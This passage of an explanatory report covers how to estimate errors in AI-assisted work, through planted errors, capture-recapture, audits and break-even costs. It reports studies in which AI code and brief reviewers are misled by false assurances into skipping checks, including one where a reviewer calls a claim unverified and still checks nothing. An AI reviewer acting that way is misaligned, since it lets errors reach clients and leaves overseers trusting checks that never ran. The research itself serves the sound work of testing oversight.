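A false warning led the model to look for the check, and it usually found the check and correctly judged the function safe. It had no reason to look after a false assurance. In its answers, the model disputed at least 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

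Liu and Gao then tested seven other models. False assurances significantly reduced four models' detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false warnings didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy. One exception was qwen-plus, a model in the original group, which disputed false assurances more often than false warnings and was not misled by the assurances.

Reviewers seem to miss errors mainly because they don't check the claims, rather than because they check and fail to recognise the errors. When asked to check each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. But it also rejected 45% of true warnings, so an organisation that used it to filter warnings could discard many real ones.

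Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but Liu and Gao found no improvement when they repeated the test on new ones. A separate step that checked each claim and showed the model which ones had failed worked better, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on functions it had not seen before. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

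The same weakness could affect other kinds of review. If a chatbot adds "all citations verified" to a brief, an AI reviewer may treat the statement as evidence and skip the check. Removing such statements before the review would be a form of blinding, but it would also remove some that are true and useful. When Liu and Gao removed all of them, deepseek-chat's detection rate for flaws fell by 10 percentage points in cases where the notes had been true.

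### When reviewers disagree

Outside reviewers also make mistakes and often contradict one another, which is a serious objection to relying on them for some kinds of work. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation*, a study of three bone-marrow transplant wards, found at least one error in 98.8% of doses. It suggests that rates vary so much between studies partly because researchers define errors differently. Some, for example, count a medicine given at the wrong time. A reviewer with a narrower definition could watch the same nurses and report far fewer errors.

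Researchers can measure disagreement by having two people review the same items separately. The percentage of items on which they agree can be misleading, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 outputs, five of them the same (invented figures). They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so they agree 90% of the time. By chance alone, they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. Researchers conventionally call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

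Luthra and colleagues show how much kappa depends on the question raters are asked. When two people sorted 60 messages by purpose, such as proposing an idea or reporting a finding, kappa was only 0.47. The sample deliberately included hard cases, and much of the disagreement was between similar categories. When a person and the AI audit judged whether a contribution concerned routine operations or scientific method, kappa was 0.65.

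High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. The audit's paired AI raters agreed at 0.86 or above, but both were the same model given differently worded instructions, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Luthra and colleagues therefore had two OpenAI models and a person check the results. The person confirmed 62–86% of the chains of events the audit had reconstructed, depending on the sample. When the researchers kept only the corrections that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share involving two or more participants was 58–70%, almost the same as before.

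If reviewers still disagree after they have discussed the definitions, an employer shouldn't use their verdicts to calculate a catch rate, but can ask them a narrower question. For example, reviewers who can't agree on whether the housing brief is persuasive should still agree on whether its rent figure matches the official table.

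## Estimating the errors that nobody found

A reviewer who finds 30 errors in a batch of AI-written briefs has shown that the batch contained at least 30. The number she missed depends on her catch rate, which she can't work out from her own findings. Her employer can estimate that number by planting errors for her to find, or by comparing her findings with a second reviewer's. If she checks a random sample and finds nothing wrong, the employer can calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

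### Planting errors

Suppose a manager plants 50 errors in the briefs (all figures in this example are invented). The reviewer catches 20 of them, a catch rate of 40%. She also finds 30 natural errors, meaning ones that nobody planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are 40% of the total:

natural errors = natural errors found ÷ catch rate on planted errors = 30 ÷ (20/50) = 75

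So about 45 natural errors escaped, though this figure is rough even if the assumption holds. Catching 20 of the 50 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate of 26% to 55% (a 95% interval), which would put the total number of natural errors between about 55 and 114. Someone also has to confirm that the 30 natural errors found are real. If ten were false alarms, the estimated total would drop from 75 to 50.

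The same calculation works for the AI checker in *To Err Is Human*, which found 60% of planted mistakes and 263 confirmed natural ones in 60 papers. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 natural mistakes, or 7.3 per paper, compared with the 4.4 the checker found. But the checker found 67% of planted mistakes in mathematics and 54% in cross-references, so the estimate depends on the planted and natural mistakes having a similar mix of types.

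A brief full of planted errors could also make the reviewer more careful than usual. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by spreading 12 errors over three copies of each scientific paper, with no more than four in any copy. A fourth copy has no planted errors and is used to measure false alarms.

### Planted errors are often easier to find

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of planted and real errors. In it, 12 AI models reviewed code that describes computer circuits. For each of 42 circuits, every model judged one version with a real bug, made by an AI code generator, and another with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, while real bugs sit in code that the AI generated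 to look right.

This difference would hardly affect an estimate of the total. The models found 476 real bugs, and dividing by their 98.2% catch rate on planted bugs gives 485, close to the true 504. But the estimate of how many escaped would be 9, about a third of the true 28.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found a much larger gap when they tested five AI models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real code changes that had fixed bugs. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. However, the median real change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 for the planted bugs. The answer key for the real bugs also came automatically from the lines programmers had changed, and some of those changes only tidied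 the code. The drop in score therefore can't show how much harder real bugs are to find.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who used an AI assistant in an introductory programming course. When the assistant wrote correct code, the software usually planted a bug in it. When the first code a student received for a task contained a planted bug, the student's next step succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the bug was the assistant's own. But the students could see that the code had failed a test, so the study measured how well they repaired errors, not whether they noticed them. The planted bugs also appeared only in problems the assistant had already solved, which is one reason the researchers don't claim that planting made the bugs easier to fix.

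The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches also depends on which kinds are planted. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs about company results against official filings. It caught 89% of planted errors that gave another company's figure, but only 44–67% of other kinds, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period.

If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the estimate of escaped errors will be too low. If the reviewer who found 30 natural errors had caught only 20% of all the natural errors, there would have been 150 in total, and 120 would have escaped instead of 45. A manager can reduce this problem by planting copies of real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed, though these will still be somewhat too easy to find, because someone eventually found them.

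### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their security staff with planted errors every day. Their software inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners. About 100 images per screener were enough for an initial comparison, but decisions about individuals would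 need more.

The scores are less useful for estimating how many weapons get through. Screeners found an average of 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of these images, and 34% showed visible flaws or an implausible scene.

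The covert tests also used planted threats, so neither measure gives the catch rate for real smugglers. A weapon that nobody notices leaves no record. Planting also changes how people work. At Buser's airport, 2.9% of the images contained a planted threat, far more than the share of passengers who carry a real one. Airports plant threats partly because people tend to miss rare targets. An office that plants errors for a month and then stops can't assume that its reviewers will stay as alert.

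### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Capture-recapture, as this method is called, also works for errors. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same report separately. Ana finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 of these are the same (invented figures). Ben found half of Ana's errors, which suggests that he catches half of all errors. His 30 would then be half of the total:

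total errors = Ana's errors × Ben's errors ÷ errors both found = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so both missed about 10.

This method doesn't require anyone to invent realistic errors, but all the findings must be real errors. If Ana and Ben each also reported ten false alarms, with none in common, the estimate would rise to 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. The reviewers must also find a reasonable number of the same errors. If each finds only ten errors, the estimate is 50 when they share two and 25 when they share four.

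The most important assumption is that Ben is no more likely to find an error Ana found than one she missed. Suppose a report contains 100 errors. Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of catching each of 60 errors, but neither can see the other 40. On average, each finds 30 errors and they share 15, so the estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60. They have found 45 different errors and would conclude that 15 remain, when 55 do. Adding reviewers who also can't see those 40 errors would make everyone more confident in the wrong total.

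The estimate can be too low even when every error is visible. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy, with each reviewer catching 80% of them, and 50 are hard, with each catching 20%. Each reviewer finds 50 errors on average, and they share 34 (32 easy and 2 hard). The estimate is about 74. With large numbers of errors, the general relationship is:

estimate ≈ true total × (Ana's catch rate × Ben's catch rate) ÷ share of errors both catch

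The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. If their findings are independent, the share of errors both catch equals the product of their catch rates, and the estimate is right. If the same errors are hard for both reviewers, their findings overlap more than that, and the estimate is too low.

The formula overestimates the total when reviewers specialise in different kinds of error. In the hospital study by Jha and colleagues, chart reviewers found 65% of the 617 known drug injuries, a computer found 45%, and only 12% were found by both. The formula would put the total at about 1,500, which may be much too high because the chart reviewers and the computer tended to find different injuries.

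Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document or program. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) summarises earlier tests in which capture-recapture was more accurate than fitting a curve to the number of defects found, but notes that good estimates need at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that names three capture-recapture estimators as the most effective. Two allow some errors to be harder to find than others, and the third allows some reviewers to be better than others.

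These versions can reduce the bias from hard-to-find errors, because a large number of errors only one inspector found suggests there are others nobody found. They can't correct for errors invisible to every inspector, since such errors don't affect the counts.

### Blind spots that reviewers share with an AI

Repeated reviews by the same AI model aren't independent. When Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on every piece of code, all five agreed for 93–94% of the items, and a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. Different models can also miss the same errors. All five models that Kumar and colleagues tested found nothing in 19 of the 150 code samples, and every system that Litvak tested missed the same seven omissions.

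Human experts seem to vary more than AI models in the problems they notice. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that AI models listed similar limitations when they assessed cancer research papers, while experts generally listed different ones. People who use the same chatbot may lose some of that variety. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), reviewers of the same scientific paper now make more of the same criticisms than they used to. This was true even of reviews that an AI detector didn't flag, though the study can't show that AI use caused the change.

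If Ana and Ben both relied on the same chatbot, they might share 28 errors instead of 20. The estimated total would fall from 60 to 43, and having found 42 between them, they would conclude that only one was left. A large overlap can mean that two reviewers found nearly everything or that they think alike, but the formula always assumes the first.

Reviewers can also share a blind spot with the AI that did the work. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of someone asking how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious database query counts the records that name the state in the location column. It returns 2 instead of the correct 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. An AI could write the same query every time, and two analysts who didn't know the column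 was no longer filled in could both approve it.

A person and an AI may find more errors together than either would alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. But if the person and the AI look for different kinds of errors, the formula can overestimate how many remain, as in the hospital example.

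### Audits that find nothing

When errors are rare, an auditor may check a random sample of finished work and find nothing wrong. Suppose she checks 300 briefs and all of them are correct (invented figures). If 1% of all the briefs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is the rule of three:

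upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

The 3 comes from solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *q* is the error rate and *n* is the number of items. For small error rates, *q* is approximately ln(20) ÷ *n*, and ln(20) is almost exactly 3. The result is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower.

Lijo applied the rule to 140 AI-written briefs in which an automatic comparison with company filings found no errors, and got a limit of 2.1%. He calls this generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If briefs from the same set tended to be right or wrong together, there would be only about 20 independent checks, and the limit would be 14%.

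The rule applies only if the audit finds no errors. An auditor who finds one error in 300 briefs can't correct it and then apply the rule to the other 299. Her upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ 300, or 1.6%.

She may also miss errors. If she catches only 40% of wrong briefs, a clean audit shows that the rate of errors she would catch is below 1%, so the true rate could be up to 2.5%:

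upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of items checked × auditor's catch rate)

She would have to check 750 briefs to bring the limit back down to 1%. If her 40% catch rate came from a test with 50 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 26%, which would raise the limit for 300 briefs to 3.8%.

A catch rate this low is plausible for some work. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the notes with errors. At that catch rate, if they audited 300 notes and found no errors, the upper limit on the share of notes with errors would be about 4%. But the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, and the vendor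 has an interest in making it look good.

### Choosing a method

Planting errors suits routine review of many similar items, such as X-ray images or AI-generated ratings, especially when an employer wants to compare reviewers or track them over time. The employer has to remove the planted errors before the work goes out. For one long report or program, where planted errors could do damage and natural errors are plentiful, comparing several reviewers makes more sense. If those reviewers have similar training or use the same AI, the resulting estimate is probably a minimum. Clean audits are best for work that is nearly always right, since two reviewers would find too few errors to compare.

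An employer can also combine the methods by planting errors in the audit sample to measure the auditor's catch rate. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, to test whether the auditor notices when a brief is missing information.

None of these calculations can reveal errors that every reviewer would consider correct. To find them, someone has to compare a random sample of the work with an outside source, as the housing charity could do with its rent figures.

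## What escaped errors cost and how much checking pays

The quickest way to save time with an AI tool is to skip the checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same tool to write the same brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, but leaves in both wrong figures, which a client or colleague may have to deal with. She would look far more productive on a timesheet, so a study of time saved also has to count the errors in the finished work, both with the tool and without it.

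### The break-even cost of an error

A tool that makes work faster without adding errors is worth using, and one that makes it slower without removing any isn't. If the work is faster but contains more errors, the decision depends on how much an error costs. Lijo calculates the cost at which the tool stops paying:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ added probability of an error

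In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks. The break-even point is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error, so the tool saves time overall only if each added error causes less than ten hours of work later. A tool that makes work slower but more accurate saves time overall only if each error it prevents would have caused more work than the break-even figure.

The time lost per error here is an average over all the added errors, including harmless ones. The housing charity's wrong rent figure might waste two minutes if the director spots it, or far more if the council bases a policy on it. Working time is also a poor measure of some harms, such as an injury to a patient.

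### Consultants who used GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, asked 373 consultants which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They designed the task to be hard for GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

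| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Minutes saved | | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Added probability of a wrong answer | | 13.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Break-even cost of an error | | 49 minutes | 47 minutes |

For the group with the overview, 11.5 ÷ 0.245 gives a break-even point of about 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation did less damage than losing 47 minutes of a consultant's time, and a company that invests in the wrong brand will usually lose far more than that. Uncertainty in the error rate alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 33 to 83 minutes. Adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds and their performance on an earlier task gives about 46 minutes with the overview and 32 without it.

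The wrong answers were also persuasive. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated each recommendation's coherence on a ten-point scale. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. A client would probably have found the GPT-4 users' mistakes harder to spot, and so would have borne more of the harm.

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and a leading 2026 model might well solve this problem, so the 47 minutes isn't an estimate for current tools. That figure wasn't typical of GPT-4 either. Consultants who used it to develop a new shoe, a task that suited the model, worked faster and gave better answers.

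### How the cost reaches other people

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that output had roughly doubled by April 2026. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's productivity measure did not capture these changes in reviewing.

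The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is some evidence that quality held up, but developers reverse a change only when they find something wrong with it. Even if the error rate stayed constant, twice as many changes would contain twice as many errors.

An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), shows how the work can move from one group to another. It examined Microsoft's open-source projects after the first release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Among less active contributors, those who had previously contributed least submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code changes of their own. The researchers compared programming languages that Copilot officially supported with others, so they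 didn't know which developers had used it. Copilot was also much weaker then than today's agents.

Sometimes nobody takes on the extra reviewing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

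Teams can hand some of the checking back to the person who submits the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers were more willing to spend time on AI-written code if the contributor had explained it, tested it beyond the automated checks and remained responsible for it after the merge.

### When checking pays

Checking everything can also waste time. In *Counting the Bandages*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Lijo adapts search theory from the 1940s and 1950s to work out how long a person should check a draft. The model uses three quantities, all in minutes: *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *c* is the time lost later if an error escapes, and *R* is the time needed to repair an error before the work goes out.

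Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error. The first minute of checking then has a chance of about *q* ÷ *k* of finding one, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking pays if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes:

*q* × (*c* − *R*) ÷ *k* > 1, which means *q* > *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If *k* is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If the tool is wrong less often than that, checking costs more than it saves. Otherwise, the worker should check until the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found falls to 0.85%.

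| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Lowering the tool's error rate from 30% to 1% saves 17 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work, because the worker responds by checking less. Making errors easier to find does reduce them. If links to sources cut *k* to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the share of drafts that go out with errors both fall to 0.42%.

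The worker also has to know the tool's error rate. By the rule of three, an employer would need to audit about 350 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%.

### The cost of trusting a tool too much

Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time but the worker believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. With the same time assumptions, she checks for 11.5 minutes less than she should and spends about 0.8 minutes less on repairs, so she appears to save 12.3 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of her drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%. The extra errors take up an average of 45.8 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she instead thought the tool was wrong ten times as often as it was, she would waste only about 7 minutes per draft. The model leaves out false alarms, which could increase the time lost to distrust.

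Some of these results depend on every minute of checking having the same chance of finding an error that is still hidden. If obvious errors turn up at once and subtle ones take much longer, the checking times in the table are wrong and the share of errors that escape is no longer constant. That share also varies if the worker stops as soon as she finds one error. Then 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the tool's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so the better tool leads to slightly more escaped errors.

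The table also assumes that *k* stays the same as tools improve. If a better tool's remaining errors take an average of 10 minutes to find, the threshold doubles to 1.7%, and more errors may escape than before.

The conclusion about trusting a tool too much is more robust. No matter how the chance of finding an error changes over time, someone who expects fewer errors has less reason to check, and checking less can't uncover more of them. People check less when they expect a tool to be right, as Agarwal's fact-checkers did, but Lijo has no data on whether people stop checking at the point his model recommends.

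### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers instead, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes lost. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes and save time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

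When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 10% and above, it checked all nine figures in every review.

He then gave it drafts, 30% of which were wrong. When he told it the true rate, no errors escaped in 40 reviews. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated time values, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes per draft to escaped errors.

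The reviewer followed its instructions sensibly, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which a full check is worthwhile, but it failed because the 3% figure was false. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the misses came from not looking. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't reliably help. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

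### What each kind of evidence costs

An employer who wants to know the true error rate has to pay for that information too.

| Evidence | Main cost | What it is best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A few minutes per person | Reasons, skipped checks and near misses | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Interaction logs | Setting up the software, and workers' privacy | Finding work that people may not have checked | Whether the output was right |
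| External review | Expert time for every item | Establishing which outputs were wrong | Errors the reviewer also misses, and often their causes |

Hospitals face a similar choice. *A Narrative Review of Adverse Event Detection, Monitoring, and Prevention* describes direct observation as an effective method but the most expensive one, and chart review as slow and labour-intensive. Triggers like those in Classen's study reduce the work of chart review, because reviewers fully investigate only the charts that contain a trigger.

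### Combining audits, logs and reports

An employer can use random audits to estimate the error rate, logs to choose where to audit more heavily, and workers' reports to find out why the errors happened. In an invented example, a firm produces 2,000 AI-written briefs a month, and its logs show that workers opened no source for 400 of them. An auditor randomly selects 100 briefs from that group and 100 from the rest, and spends 20 minutes checking each.

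| Invented figures | No source opened | Source opened |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs produced | 400 | 1,600 |
| Briefs audited | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong briefs found | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated wrong briefs in the whole group | 48 | 48 |
| Audit time per wrong brief found | 167 minutes | 667 minutes |

The estimated total is 96 wrong briefs, or 4.8%. Adding the two samples would give 15 out of 200, or 7.5%, which is too high because the auditor deliberately checked more of the riskier briefs. The estimate is still rough, because three errors in 100 briefs are compatible with about 10 to 136 wrong ones among the 1,600.

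Suppose the firm audits briefs before they go out, and catching an error saves 590 minutes, as in Lijo's example. Auditing the briefs whose writers opened no source takes 167 minutes per error caught, far less than it saves. Auditing the others takes 667 minutes per error, more than it saves, but the firm should still audit some of them. Otherwise it wouldn't know that about half of its errors were in that group, or notice if the logs stopped being useful for choosing which briefs to audit.

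The auditor shouldn't know which group a brief comes from, because she might look harder at the ones she expects to be wrong. The table counts only the errors she finds, so if she misses some, the true total is higher.

The firm can then ask the writers of the 15 wrong briefs what they did. It should also ask some writers of correct briefs the same questions. If most of the first group say they were in a hurry, that explains little unless the second group were less rushed. The answers may also reveal problems with the logs, such as a failure to record checks made on a printed report.

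### Food-assistance payments

The United States already uses random audits in SNAP, the federal programme that helps low-income households buy food. Every month, state auditors take a random sample of households that receive benefits, re-examine their files, interview them again and record any payment error and its cause. Auditing every household this way would take too long, so states also want quicker checks before payments go out.

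*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses the audit data to simulate three ways of targeting these checks. In one, a statistical model ranks households by risk of error, and reviewers search the files of the riskiest. In another, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search files without flags.

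Twenty-seven jurisdictions had error rates of 6% or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores and 19 for AI flags. Risk scores typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method where both succeeded.

Most of that difference comes from the assumed times and success rates. The simulation assumes that reviewers take 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors, so each correction takes an average of 7.8 minutes. An ordinary search of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors. If one part in ten contained an error (a made-up figure), each correction would take an average of 200 minutes. When the simulation raises the success rate of ordinary searches to 90%, risk scores cost only 2.5 times as much as the combined method. When it doubles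 the search time, they cost 14 times as much.

The AI flags often fell short because they could only point to errors visible in the file, which left out any income the applicant never mentioned. The combined method narrowly failed in the District of Columbia, partly because reviewers never searched the rest of a flagged file. A version that let them do so succeeded in all 27 jurisdictions, though it usually cost more.

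No state has shown that an AI system can flag these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. The simulation's costs also exclude the expense of building the system and the burden on applicants who have to answer mistaken queries.

### Who gains from finding errors

A worker may skip a check that her employer would want, because most of the time lost to a mistake can be other people's. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, but only 60 of them are hers (invented figures). By Lijo's formula, checking saves her time only if the tool is wrong more than 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, of the time. The threshold for everyone affected is 0.85%, so if the tool is wrong 8% of the time, she saves time by skipping checks that would save time overall.

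Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict with a more general model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They show that workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias. A small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can also determine whether she checks the AI's work at all. The main results are mathematical, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does.

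Employers can have the same incentive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when firms aren't liable for unverified failures, their spending on verification falls towards the minimum. By contrast, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models checks such as hidden tests of an AI agent's code and finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification. In its model, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise overall welfare if firms face no common risk. But moving some spending from extra AI capacity to verification would raise welfare too.

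SNAP gives states a strong reason to find errors. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of their benefit costs, which is generally far more than the simulated cost of the reviews. Because the rate comes from random audits, a state can't reduce it by discouraging staff from reporting mistakes. But it could reduce the rate in harmful ways, and some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. The audits also sample only households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a complicated application wouldn't raise a state's error rate.

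Paying people for every error they report can also backfire. The open-source project cURL used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. According to Xu and colleagues, it ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time without revealing useful problems. Paying only for confirmed errors reduces the incentive to send bad reports, but someone still has to read the ones that arrive.

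Punishing people for the errors they report makes those errors harder to find. Suppose a firm's staff know of 60 mistakes and report 40 (invented figures). The firm then starts cutting bonuses over reported mistakes, and the next year staff know of another 60 but report only 10. Reports have fallen by three-quarters, but the work is no better, and the firm has lost 30 explanations of what went wrong. Edmondson's findings on hospital units suggest that the firm would also be punishing its most honest teams. It would do better to promise not to penalise mistakes that people report themselves, and to judge progress by random audits. If reports then fell while the audited error rate stayed at 4.8%, the firm would know that the drop didn't reflect better work.
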